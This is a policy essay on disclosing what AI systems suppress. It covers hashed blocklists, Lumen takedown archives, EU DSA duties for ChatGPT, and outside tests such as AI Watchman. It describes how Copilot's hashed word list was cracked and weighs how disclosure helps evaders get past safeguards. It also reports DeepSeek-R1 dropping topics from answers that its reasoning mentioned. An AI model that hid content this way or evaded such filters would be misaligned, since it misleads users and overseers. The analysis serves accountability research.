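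When Google can't share a request, it sometimes links to a standard placeholder page on Lumen instead. There are separate placeholders for several countries and for subjects such as privacy and child safety. A placeholder discloses no details of the request, but its category can reveal what kind of request it was. A link to the privacy placeholder that appeared only on affected name searches would confirm that someone had made a privacy request. An AI company should therefore use a single placeholder for all complaints from private individuals.

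Delaying publication makes it harder to connect an entry with a recent event. If a newspaper reports an arrest on Monday and a new privacy rule appears on Wednesday, readers can guess who asked for it. Guessing would be harder if the rule appeared in a batch three months later. But the delay would also keep a mistaken or fraudulent block from public scrutiny for those three months, so the independent archive and regulators should receive the entry immediately even if the public has to wait.

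For totals, a company can set a minimum group size and withhold any count below, say, ten. Readers can sometimes recover a withheld count by subtraction. If the company reports 240 privacy blocks for the whole EU and 238 for all member states except Malta, then Malta has two. To prevent this, the company would have to withhold at least one other figure.

A company can add statistical noise, a random amount, to each total before publishing it. Differential privacy is a strict form of this that guarantees that including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where the company chooses ε (epsilon). If each person adds at most one to a count, the company can meet the guarantee with noise whose average size is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, the published figure is off by about 10 on average. After seeing that figure, an observer who thought there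 was a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone had complained could raise that estimate only to about 1.1 in 1,000.

An error of 10 hardly matters in a total of 5,000, but it makes a total of 3 useless. The protection also weakens with repetition. If 12 monthly reports each count the same person, the factors multiply, and the limit rises from about 1.1 to about 3.3. Noise is suitable for large totals of private requests, but a company should not add it to counts of government demands, which are often small and which the public needs to know exactly.

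### Hashed lists and the Copilot words

A company might hope to publish its list of blocked names in coded form, using a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that looks random. The same name always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the name. People could then compute the code for their own name and check whether it was on the list.

Anyone else could do the same with every other name. An attacker with 100 million candidate names and a computer that makes 10 million guesses a second could try them all in ten seconds. Hashing protects a long random password because there are too many possibilities to try, but there are comparatively few names, and most are easy to find.

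The usual improvements only slow the attacker down. The company can add different random text, called a salt, to each name before hashing, but it has to publish the salts so that people can check the list. The attacker then needs ten seconds per entry, or less than three hours for a list of 1,000. The company can also choose a hash function that takes a tenth of a second per guess. A single processor would then need about 116 days to try all the candidates against one entry. But an employer checking one job applicant needs only one guess per entry. Only a secret key held by the company would prevent this, and then people could no longer check the list themselves.

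In 2021, GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, came with a hashed list of words that it would not accept as input or produce as output. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that the list contained 1,170 words. His *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (2021) shows how weak the protection was. The hash function started with a fixed number and, for each letter, multiplied the running value by 33 and combined the result with the letter's numerical code. It used no salt, and its output was only 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. Dolan-Gavitt added the function to a password-cracking program, which could then test guesses against the list.

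According to NYU's *Banned*, the decoded words included offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment. The weak hash served the public here because it exposed political choices that GitHub had no privacy reason to hide, but a list of abuse victims' names hashed the same way would have been just as easy to decode.

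Short hashes can also implicate the wrong people, because different names can have the same 32-bit code. If someone tested 100 million names against a list of 1,170 evenly distributed codes, about 27 names would match by chance, and people with those names would wrongly appear to be on the list.

### What to publish about one blocked name

When a company blocks information about a private individual, it should publish neither the person's name nor a hash of it. It also has to protect details that look harmless but could identify the person. In the invented case of Jordan Sample, who wanted a chatbot to stop giving out a home address, the public entry included the number P-318 and exact dates. If the notice in a conversation about Sample also included that number, any user could connect the name with the entry. Someone who tested the same names every week could do so from the date alone.

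Notices to users should therefore refer to a general privacy rule, with one number for all private individuals. The individual entry can have its own number, which never appears in a conversation, and should give a three-month period instead of exact dates. The company should publish the entry only when at least nine others have the same details apart from the number. For Sample, it could read:

> P-318 is a privacy rule for a private individual, made at that person's request. It started between January and March 2026, and its legal ground is Article 17 of the GDPR. An output filter withholds contact details in all countries.

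This doesn't mention that the first version blocked the whole name and affected a novelist who shared it. The company should count that mistake in its yearly total of privacy rules it narrowed or withdrew, and outside reviewers should be able to read the full file.

If nobody requested the block, the company should note that in the entry and tell the affected person privately if it can reach them. Otherwise a faulty tool could keep someone unnamed for years, and they would never know to object.

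A different rule should apply to public officials when the block concerns their official conduct. Google reserves the right to send Lumen the name of someone who complains of defamation if the public interest is high, and it decides case by case. An AI company should have the same exception, but an outside reviewer should decide when it applies, because the company may prefer not to offend a powerful complainant.

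## Disclosing without helping people evade the safeguard

Even an entry that identifies nobody may help someone get around the rule it describes. An AI company can therefore argue for secrecy on grounds of safety as well as privacy. The argument has three premises:

1. Disclosure tells evaders something they do not already know.
2. That knowledge makes evasion easier.
3. The added harm outweighs the gain in accountability.

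A company that can establish all three premises for some detail of a rule has a good reason to withhold that detail. But the premises may hold for one detail and fail for another, so a disclosure scheme should apply the argument to each field of an entry, not to the whole rule.

A rough formula for the harm makes the premises easier to test:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with disclosure − success rate without it) × average harm per success

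Suppose users make 1,000 attempts a year to get a chatbot to reproduce a blocked song lyric, and publishing the filter's exact terms raises their success rate from 40% to 45%. That adds 50 successes, each of which does the songwriter very little harm. Now suppose users make 100 attempts to get past a weapons safeguard, and disclosure raises their success rate from 1% to 3%. That adds only two successes, but either could contribute to many deaths. The formula also treats the number of attempts as fixed, though publicity might increase it.

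### What evaders already know

Users can discover many blocks just by triggering them. Anyone who typed one of the blocked names into ChatGPT could see that something had stopped the answer. A determined evader would therefore have learned very little from a published list, while people who never typed the names, including those on the list, would have learned much more. Evaders have a reason to test a system repeatedly and ordinary users do not, so keeping quiet about a visible block mostly prevents ordinary users from learning about it.

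Silent suppression is different because evaders may not realise they have failed. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for hiding one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. But it published the rule and hid only the individual cases where it applied, so it evidently thought evaders would gain little from knowing the rule existed.

A notice in the conversation gives evaders some help, because they can learn from it whether each attempt worked. A plain refusal helps them nearly as much. A company can respond by watching for repeated attempts and suspending the accounts responsible.

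### Policies and detection methods

If a company publishes a rule against helping people make nerve agents, a would-be poisoner learns nothing useful, because everyone expects such a rule. The detection method is far more sensitive, including what the software examines, how suspicious a request must look before it acts, and which cases it is known to miss. Search engines make the same distinction when they publish their policies on spam but not all the signals they use to find it.

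The distinction doesn't hold for a simple filter that looks for exact words, because the list of words is also the detection method. With a trained classifier, the company can publish a detailed policy and still reveal little about where the classifier makes mistakes.

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should remain secure when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a safeguard that fails once people understand it is a bad one, which is a reason not to keep even its method secret. That reasoning only partly applies to content filters, which have no key and whose weaknesses may take months to fix or have no complete fix. But a company that relies on secrecy alone has a weak safeguard, and somebody outside the company has to see the method to find that out.

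### Lumen as a directory of pirated films

Copyright owners have long argued that Lumen helps people evade takedowns. In 2014 Sandra Aistars, who led the Copyright Alliance, an industry group whose members included the big film studios, told a congressional subcommittee that the database was "repugnant" to the purposes of the takedown law. TorrentFreak's *ChillingEffects DMCA Archive Is Repugnant, Copyright Group Says* (2014) reports her argument that the site had become "the largest repository of URLs hosting infringing content on the internet" because it published notices with their web addresses intact. She also said that publishing senders' names exposed artists to harassment. Wendy Seltzer, the project's founder, replied that it removed unnecessary personal details but kept what researchers needed to see who had asked for what to be removed.

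Aistars had a point about the addresses, since anyone who has one can still open the delisted page. Most entries in an AI record would be less risky, because a description of a rule doesn't contain the answer the rule blocks.

It is unclear whether many people used the notices this way. Techdirt's *Copyright Alliance Attacks ChillingEffects.org As 'Repugnant'* argued that practically nobody did, since the database was incomplete and pirates had better tools. One commenter disagreed. He had recently used a takedown notice to find a stream of the television series *True Detective*, and thought reported links were less likely than others to be bait. Another reader, commenting on Techdirt's *Chilling Effects On Chilling Effects As DMCA Archive Deletes Self From Google* (2015), described doing this occasionally, but only after trying many dead or irrelevant links.

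Copyright owners' software found the notices. According to TorrentFreak's *Google Protects Chilling Effects From Takedown Notices*, HBO asked Google 240 times to delist pages of the database, Microsoft 99 times and NBC Universal 65 times. Google refused. TorrentFreak thought most of these requests were accidental. An anti-piracy firm's software would find an infringing address inside an old notice and report the notice, which produced a new notice with more addresses in it. Software could therefore find the links, but these requests don't show whether viewers followed them.

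Two other figures bear on whether published notices help people find pirated material, but neither settles it. *Who Watches the Watchmen* (2019), by Ibosiola and colleagues, examined complaints about more than a billion URLs and found that a sizeable portion of the domains went offline soon afterwards, which would make old notices a poor way to find such material. Lumen had more than ten million visits in 2018, but that count doesn't distinguish people looking for pirated material from reporters.

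No study seems to have measured whether open notices increased access to removed material. Lumen's visit records might have allowed such a study, because Lumen later hid the full addresses. If many visitors had come for pirated films, visits to notices about films should have fallen much more sharply after that change than visits to notices about news articles. According to the published evidence, some people used the database to find pirated material, but nobody has shown that many did.

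### The Munich ruling

In 2017 a German court accepted a similar complaint about defamation, according to the lawyer Mirko Brüß on the intellectual property law blog The IPKat (2017). Google searches for a company's name together with the German word for "suspected fraud" returned headlines saying that prosecutors were investigating the company for fraud. They were actually investigating it for investment fraud, a separate offence that requires neither a completed deception nor any damage. The company won an order against Google, which removed the result.

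Google then put a line on the results page with a link to Lumen, where the notice still contained the address of the removed page. The company asked Google to drop the link. *Munich Higher Regional Court issues preliminary injunction against Google*, by LHR, the law firm that represented the company, quotes Google's answer that transparency towards users was a top priority. Google added that the company could withdraw its request if it didn't want the reference to appear, but that Google might then restore the result.

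The regional court sided with Google because users who reached Lumen still had to click another link to read the false statement. On June 7, 2017, the Munich Higher Regional Court reversed that decision and issued a temporary injunction. It reasoned that Google's main function was to help people find pages they would otherwise struggle to find, and that it made no difference whether they needed one click or two. Google could have forced a full trial, so the ruling is not a final judgment on links to Lumen.

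The court was right that Google had largely undone its own removal, but the ruling does not require secrecy about removals. Brüß suggested publishing notices with the addresses redacted, and after the ruling he noticed that Lumen had redacted them in this notice. One of the blog's readers fairly countered that anyone who reads the notice also learns that the company disputes the accusation, which the original headline would not have told them.

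Redaction did not fully protect the company either, because another reader explained how to identify it by searching Lumen for the German phrase quoted in the article. For AI, the ruling suggests that a notice in a conversation should never link to an entry that contains the withheld material or a direct route to it. An entry that repeated a false accusation to explain why the AI company blocks it would have the same fault as Google's link.

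### How Lumen restricted access

Lumen has reduced public access in stages. In January 2015 it asked search engines to stop listing its notice pages, so people could no longer come across a notice by searching for a film, although they could still follow the link at the bottom of Google's results. The whole site also briefly vanished from Google, which Seltzer described as a mistake.

In May 2019, Lumen (2019) announced "small but significant changes" to what visitors could see without logging in. In their *Written Statement of Adam Holland and Christopher Bavitz* (2019) to a European Commission meeting, two of the people who run Lumen explained that the public would see only the domain of each reported page. A visitor can tell that a notice targets a certain newspaper, but not which article. Holland and Bavitz conceded that the change had caused "consternation" among users, and defended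 it as a balance between privacy and research.

By 2020, members of the public had to submit an email address to get a single-use link to a full notice. Lumen now limits them to one notice a day by this route. Accredited researchers can see full web addresses and search the database with their own software. According to Hacking, but Legal's *Lumen's Quiet Veto on DMCA Abuse Investigations*, Holland told TorrentFreak at the time that the changes responded to concerns about people using Lumen as a directory of infringing links and would reduce the staff's workload. He said they would "in no way" compromise researchers' experience. A representative of an anti-piracy company, whose clients welcomed the change, still worried that it could hinder legitimate research.

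*Hacking, but Legal* describes how its own journalist ran into such an obstacle. In February 2026 she asked Lumen for software access to study one prolific sender of takedown notices, who she suspected was targeting lawful reporting. She planned to publish the results as journalism, a purpose Lumen lists as acceptable. Lumen replied the next morning that her plans did not "align with Lumen's current goals and mission", and did not answer when she asked why. Its terms allow it to refuse access for any reason. She found no appeal procedure and no figures on how many people Lumen turns away.

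This account comes from only one side, and Lumen may have had a good reason that it did not give. But the refusal matters because the public route is too slow to be a substitute. At one notice a day, someone with a single email address would need 27 years to read the more than 10,000 requests filed under the name DRF Corporation.

Studies of abuse depend on details that the public view now hides or limits. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that helped run the database, had argued in a court brief that researchers must study notices as copyright owners send them (EFF 2010). Holland and Bavitz cite as an example a study by Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren of about 10,000 removal requests to Google concerning Israeli websites. Only 34% of the copyright notices raised a copyright issue. The others concerned matters such as libel or invasion of privacy, which the researchers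 could discover only by reading what the senders had written.

Tax Policy Associates and Press Gazette both exposed false notices after 2020, despite restricted access. Tiered access can therefore protect sensitive details without hiding abuse, provided the people who need those details can get them. An AI archive should publish its criteria for accrediting researchers, decide on applications by a deadline and give written reasons for refusals. It should also report how many applicants it refuses and let them appeal to someone who did not make the decision. Senders and companies that research could expose should have no say in who studies them.

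### Australia's leaked blacklist

Secrecy can also hide mistakes for years. In March 2009, WikiLeaks published what it described as the Australian Communications and Media Authority's confidential blacklist, which makers of internet filters used. At the time, the government planned to make internet providers block such pages for everyone. The Sydney Morning Herald reported that about half of the roughly 2,400 addresses had nothing to do with child sexual abuse. These included poker sites, ordinary pornography, Wikipedia entries, a tour operator and a dentist in Queensland.

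Some of this was not over-blocking, because the rules covered more than child abuse material. The dentist's site is a clearer case of over-blocking. He told the newspaper that intruders had once put pornographic listings on it, and that he had solved the problem by changing his web provider. If the regulator had listed the site for that reason, the block stayed in place after the problem was fixed, and a public entry with a review date might have prompted somebody to check.

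The communications minister, Stephen Conroy, denied that the document was the official list, which he said had contained 1,061 addresses on that date. He accepted that the two lists shared some addresses. Outsiders could not check the rest of his denial because the official list was secret. Within days he admitted that the official list had wrongly included a page with photographs by the artist Bill Henson.

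The leak also shows why a disclosure scheme shouldn't publish every address on the list. Many of them did lead to child abuse material, and WikiLeaks made them available to anyone. The regulator could instead have published the number of entries in each category, notified the owners of ordinary businesses, and let an independent reviewer inspect a sample. That would have exposed the dentist's entry without directing anyone to the abuse material.

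A company should also plan for its secret list to leak, because everyone who applies the list needs access to it. Even without a leak, GitHub's coded list of blocked Copilot words did not stay secret. A list exposed in either way becomes public before anyone has separated the dangerous entries from the merely embarrassing ones.

### A graded scheme

The evidence from search supports three levels of disclosure. At the first level, the company discloses every suppression rule when it takes effect, including the grounds for the rule, the kind of material it covers, and the products and countries where it applies. This level has no exception for safety, because such general information gives evaders almost no help. The company still needs to group entries about private individuals and keep the dates vague to protect their identities.

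The second level covers exact terms, such as the words on a list or the detailed wording of a policy. Accredited researchers see these immediately. If publishing them would help evaders, the public sees them after a delay, such as a year after the rule starts or one month after the company replaces the terms, whichever comes first. The company should set the release date when it writes the entry, and the independent archive should release the terms on that date without asking the company again, so that the company can't keep extending the delay.

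The third level covers methods of detecting dangerous capabilities, including their settings and known weaknesses. Only regulators and auditors should see these. Researchers with special permission could still study the exact policy and a sample of wrongly blocked requests. With these, they can measure over-blocking, such as whether the safeguard stops too many chemistry students, without learning how to defeat it.

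| Rule | Public immediately | Researchers immediately, public later | Regulators and auditors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's address | That the company withholds addresses at people's request, and the legal ground | Exact terms for researchers. The public never sees the name, for reasons of privacy | Nothing further |
| A copyrighted song | The song, the owner, the demand and the countries | How much of the lyric the filter must recognise before it acts | Nothing further |
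| A political topic that a government wants suppressed | The authority, the order, the topic and the exact terms | Nothing, unless the law forbids earlier publication | Nothing further |
| Instructions for making weapons | The policy in general terms, its reason and the products affected | Detailed policy for researchers with special permission. The public sees only the parts that remain harmless | Detection method, settings and known weaknesses |

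The political rule gets the most openness because disclosing it greatly improves accountability, and people who evade it usually just read about politics. The weapons rule gets the least because disclosing it does little for accountability, and evading it could help someone build a weapon. Some of its details would be unsafe to publish even after a long delay, since instructions for making a nerve agent will be as dangerous next year as they are today.

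### What a company should show before withholding a field

Companies have reasons to exaggerate the risk of evasion, since the same secrecy can hide an embarrassing rule. The company should therefore have to justify each field it withholds to an outside reviewer, in confidence if necessary. If it cannot, the archive publishes the field. The company should show:

1. Who could misuse the field and what harm they could do with it.
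2. That they could not easily learn the same thing by using the product or reading what the company has already published.
3. That the field would make evasion noticeably easier.
4. That a vaguer description, a delay or access for researchers alone would not prevent the harm.
5. How outsiders will still be able to find mistaken blocks.
6. When the reason for secrecy will end, or when the reviewer will look at it again.

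The company can often test whether a field helps evaders by having an auditor recruit two similar groups of testers and give only one of them the field. If each group makes 200 attempts, success rates of 10% without the field and 12% with it could easily differ by chance, but rates of 10% and 30% would clearly show that the field helps. The auditor should choose the testers, because a company that wanted secrecy could pick people who would do badly without the field.

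This test is too crude for the gravest dangers because it would probably miss a rise from 1% to 3%, which was enough to matter in the weapons example. For rules about those dangers, the reviewer should accept a detailed explanation from the company's experts and check it with outside experts. For a list of political words like the one in Copilot, the company would fail the first requirement, because it could not name a serious harm that would follow if somebody got a programming assistant to write "Palestine".

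The public entry should still show which fields the company has withheld, the general reason, and the date of the next review. If a company withholds fields in half of its entries and its competitors do so in one in twenty, readers can ask why, even though they cannot see the contents.

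## Legal duties to disclose and outside checks on what is disclosed

An outside reviewer can question what a company withholds only if the company has to keep disclosing. Most search takedown disclosure is voluntary, and companies have often stopped it with little explanation.

### How voluntary disclosure lapses

Twitter, now X, paused its submissions to Lumen in April 2023, citing a review of its data-sharing policies, and Lumen still lists it as not sending. GitHub has paused its submissions for an internal privacy assessment. Reddit contributed only from May to October 2015. YouTube once shared defamation, trademark and privacy requests but no longer does, and it never shared copyright notices.

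GitHub's pause matters least because GitHub posts notices to its own public archive and still publishes yearly totals. When X stopped, outsiders lost access to the notices. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* describes one of GitHub's yearly reports, which lists 645 claims in 2025 that a project helped people get around copy protection.

Google also stopped updating its public copyright data for about five months in 2025. TorrentFreak's *Google's DMCA Transparency Report 'Freezes' After Recent Volume Surge* (2025) found that the total had been stuck at 12.3 billion URLs since mid-April and that the raw data was no longer being updated either. Google did not respond when TorrentFreak asked why. The site's *Google Search's DMCA Transparency Report Resumes, Adds 2.1 Billion 'Pirate' URLs* (2025) reported that updates resumed in September,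 with more than 2 billion additional URLs. The public total stopped updating again in May 2026.

Outsiders could still follow removals during both freezes because Google discloses them in more than one place. In 2025 it kept sending notices to Lumen, and in 2026 it kept updating the raw data. But some of the copies at Lumen had no rightsholder or URL, and one notice sent for Netflix showed the company's domain as "n[redacted]x.com". Lumen told TorrentFreak that it had not made these redactions, which suggests that Google had.

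A legal duty would make it harder for companies to stop disclosing, but it may weaken voluntary disclosure. The Global Network Initiative, a group of technology companies, civil society organisations and academics, discussed this with its members in 2026. Ross (2026), in *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice*, reports that mandatory reports seem to have reduced internal support for voluntary ones at some companies and strengthened the culture of transparency at others. Laws less often require companies to report government demands, so if the voluntary reports disappeared, the public could lose the figures it most needs. The two kinds of report may not be interchangeable either, since Google warns in its *EU DSA Report* that the figures in its voluntary reports are not necessarily comparable with those the law requires.

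### The designation of ChatGPT

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

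The stricter duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. Four months from August 31 would end on December 31, and the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the deadline as January 2027. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT with the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Commission also says that ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines.

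The figure of 159.1 million counts people who used ChatGPT to search the web, but many conversations involve no search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, but its announcement does not separate the search features from the rest of the service. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini asks whether the Commission will apply the law only to the search features or to the whole service.

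How much suppression the law can reach depends on whether it covers only ChatGPT's web searches or also its other answers. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries, and they note that the software automatically determines when to search. A filter that blocks someone's name could therefore stop two answers to the same question, one based on a web search and one not. If the law covers only search, OpenAI might have to account for blocking the search-based answer but not the other, even though the user would see no difference.

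### Which duties reach a search engine

The DSA applies to intermediary services and lists three types. A mere conduit transmits information, a caching service stores it briefly to speed up transmission, and a hosting service stores information that a user provides and asks it to store. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the stored information available to the public. The law defines a search engine as an intermediary service without assigning it to any of the three types.

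This omission matters in practice because different duties apply to different types. The table follows the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), except for the article on researchers, where it follows Vermeulen and Lemoine's description.

| Duty | Who must comply | Does it reach ChatGPT as a search engine? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain content restrictions in the terms and conditions (Article 14) | All intermediary services | Yes |
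| Publish a report on content moderation at least once a year (Article 15) | All intermediary services except small companies | Yes |
| Give affected users a statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | Only if a search engine counts as a hosting service |
| Send those statements to the public database (Article 24) | Online platforms | No, though a feature that publishes users' content might qualify separately |
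| Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, once the stricter duties begin |
| Pay for a yearly independent audit (Article 37) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, once the stricter duties begin |
| Give researchers access to data (Article 40) | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, once the stricter duties begin |

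Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services because they store people's queries to personalise later results, and users implicitly ask for this storage. They also point out that lawmakers rejected a proposal to give search engines their own category, which suggests that search engines belong in an existing one. But they concede that people may not think of storage as their main purpose when they search, and that scholars have not reached a consensus.

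If they are right, OpenAI would owe statements of reasons under Article 17, but not necessarily for refused answers, because the article covers information that the user provided. That description plainly fits a custom GPT that OpenAI removes, but it is a much poorer fit for an answer that ChatGPT has written.

The public database is even less likely to cover chatbots. In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Bassini and Andrea Palumbo note that Lorente and Gardhouse themselves accept that ChatGPT, unlike a platform, does not make users' prompts public. A company that runs only a chatbot could therefore withhold millions of answers without adding an entry to the database.

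### Whether a refused answer counts as "content moderation"

The Article 15 duty to report on content moderation does apply to ChatGPT. Article 3 defines content moderation as activities aimed, in particular, at information that is illegal or breaks the company's terms and is "provided by recipients of the service". Recipients are the people and organisations that use the service to find information or make it available.

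The narrow reading excludes refused and shortened answers. Bassini and Palumbo argue that the user provides only the prompt and the system generates the output. A company that writes its own content resembles a publisher more than an intermediary. The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews supports this comparison because the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

The broad reading is based on what the service does for its users. The DSA's definition of a search engine allows results "in any format", and a recital in the EU's AI Act (an explanatory passage before the binding articles) says the DSA should be read in a technology-neutral way. The recital, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 119 AI systems as intermediary services under the Digital Services Act*, gives the example of a chatbot that searches the web and combines several sources into a single output. Verfassungsblog's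 *Searching for Answers* (2026) draws on the "functional approach" the Commission took in its case against X to argue that substance should matter more than form. If a written answer is a search result, withholding part of it looks much like removing a link. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* goes further and treats training, system prompts, retrieval and filters as places where moderation happens.

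The broad reading offers good reasons to think ChatGPT is a search engine, but they don't settle what "content moderation" means. The two terms are defined separately, and only the definition of content moderation refers to information that recipients provide. An answer about Jonathan Turley written from the model's parameters contains nothing that a user provided except the question, so the narrow reading fits the text better for such answers.

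Two kinds of suppression fit the definition more easily. One is blocking a website from ChatGPT's search results, which OpenAI already lists among its moderation measures, because the site's owner has arguably provided the information. The other is refusing a prompt that breaks the company's terms, because the user wrote the prompt and the definition covers detecting and addressing such information. A company could therefore have to report a block by its input filter but not the same block by its output filter. No court appears to have decided the question, and companies could easily avoid a rule that depends on which filter acted first.

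Article 15 also requires reports to include the number of orders from authorities in EU member states, so an order to suppress an answer probably belongs in the report on either reading. But the article on orders against illegal content is written for orders that identify specific items, for example by URL. A general demand to stop a chatbot from discussing a subject does not fit that form, and the count excludes orders from governments outside the EU.

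### Risk assessments and audits

The risk assessment is a better way to learn about suppressed answers because it does not depend on the definition of content moderation. Article 34 requires the company behind a very large search engine to examine risks, including harm to freedom of expression and information, from the design, functioning or use of its service and "related systems". The company must also consider how its moderation systems and other algorithms affect those risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that ChatGPT's chat function may qualify as a related system, in which case the assessment would cover answers written without a search.

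OpenAI would then have to consider over-blocking as a risk in its own right. It would also have to watch for side effects when it fixes other risks, since a stricter filter against illegal content may block more lawful answers. Article 35 requires companies to particularly consider how such measures affect fundamental rights. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. A list of suppression rules and their error rates would be an obvious document to request.

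Each year an independent organisation must audit whether the company meets its duties. The auditors must not have sold it related non-audit services in the previous 12 months, audited it for more than ten years in a row or accepted a fee that depends on the result. The company must give them access to all relevant data and premises. Their opinion is positive, positive with comments or negative, and they must explain anything they could not examine. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the company has a month after receiving the recommendations to set out how it will carry them out, or to justify doing something else.

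Auditors check compliance with existing duties, though, so one who accepts the narrow reading could give a positive opinion of a report that leaves out every refused answer. The DSA offers a way to close this gap, because its audits also cover promises that companies make under its voluntary codes of conduct. If AI companies promised in such a code to keep a complete record of their suppression rules, auditors would have to check each year whether they had kept that promise, and the law would not have to change first.

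Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews reduce media pluralism. Other researchers can use whatever is publicly accessible on the service's interface. This public data is useful for studying a social network, where posts are public. Chatbot conversations are private, so anyone studying over-blocking from real conversations would need vetted access and strong protection for users' privacy.

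### Laws that require secrecy

Other laws forbid disclosure. Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the government order companies to block online material on grounds such as national security and public order. Rule 16 of the 2009 blocking rules requires strict confidentiality about requests, complaints and the action taken on them. India's Supreme Court upheld these rules in 2015, partly because officials must record their reasons in writing so that people can challenge an order in court. Such a challenge is difficult for someone who never sees the order or the reasons.

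If the government used this procedure against an AI company, the company might be unable to publish even a numbered entry with blank fields, because the rule covers the action taken as well as the request. It should still keep a complete internal entry, give it to any reviewer the law permits, and publish it if the restriction ends. It should not conceal the block by giving a false reason. A notice that an answer is unavailable in India, without a stated cause, gives users little information but doesn't mislead them.

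India's rule is unusually broad, but the problem is common. Ross reports that many types of government demand come with a non-disclosure order, and that even without one, officials sometimes threaten companies with obstruction of justice for telling a user. Participants in the discussion also described officials who flag material under a company's own rules, which most reports do not count as a government demand. For AI, Ross adds that current reports do not seem to cover whether a government tried to change training data or guardrails, the restrictions on what a model may do. A company can therefore change its model at an official's request and still report no removal orders.

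### American rules on disclosure

The United States has no general law that requires AI companies to publish what their systems suppress. The closest federal rule covers government purchasing. In July 2025, as Dai and colleagues note, the Trump administration announced that federal agencies should contract only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". The executive order lets vendors address the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. These disclosures could reveal some suppression rules to the agency buying the model, but the order doesn't require anyone to inform the public.

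California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also from 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish each new model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. These restrictions are conditions for customers, such as a ban on using the model for fraud, and would not have included ChatGPT's six blocked names.

A broader American law would face a constitutional objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court reasoned that this forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law requiring AI companies to publish their definitions of misinformation could fail for the same reason. Requiring them to publish copies of government demands seems easier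 to defend, because what an official asked for is a matter of fact.

### Repeated tests with AI Watchman

Where the law requires secrecy or does not require disclosure, outside tests may be the only public evidence of what a system suppresses. The Wikipedia experiment by Dai and colleagues is part of AI Watchman, a larger monitoring system that repeats the same tests biweekly and publishes the results on a website.

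The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that earlier research had found heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the 421 topics with 3,121 Wikipedia texts and translated the texts into Chinese. They then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat the texts, and also ran them through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate program that classifies text as harmful or harmless.

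Between 1.2% and 3.9% of the texts led to a refusal or a flag, depending on the system. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. This result is useful because outsiders checked a company's public statement about its own suppression. DeepSeek often refused the sensitive Chinese topics, unlike OpenAI's systems.

The repeated tests also revealed unannounced changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more texts related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion drugs by mail. The researchers present these changes as starting points for investigation. The timing is suggestive, but as with the change in Grok's answers about Musk, outsiders cannot tell whether the changes were deliberate.

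Of the 166 refusals by GPT-4.1 in the first run, 103 (62%) cited the length of the text. If length was the real reason, which is doubtful for some of them, these refusals had nothing to do with the topic. A tester should therefore report such refusals separately and repeat each request with a shorter passage before attributing the refusal to a suppression rule.

AI Watchman has other limits. A model that repeats a text about abortion may still avoid a direct question about abortion. Most of the topics reflect what an American polling organisation considers important. The Chinese texts are translations from English, so they may not contain the words that would trigger a filter in China. Because the texts are public, a company could also make sure its model passes this test.

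### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

Repeating a test reveals open refusals well but is less effective at detecting answers that leave something out. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such omissions in DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before its answer. If a subject appears in the reasoning but not in the answer, it may have been removed in between.

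They collected 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China, and asked the model in Mandarin to comment on each. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. They ran the tests in February and March 2025.

Only 12 of the 646 topics (1.9%) led to an open failure, meaning an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 topics (11.1%), the reasoning contained at least one keyword from the question but the answer contained none, which the researchers count as a second type of censorship. This second type was most common for legal institutions, politics and historical events, and it did not occur for any of the 20 comparison topics. Counting only open failures would have missed 72 of the 84 cases.

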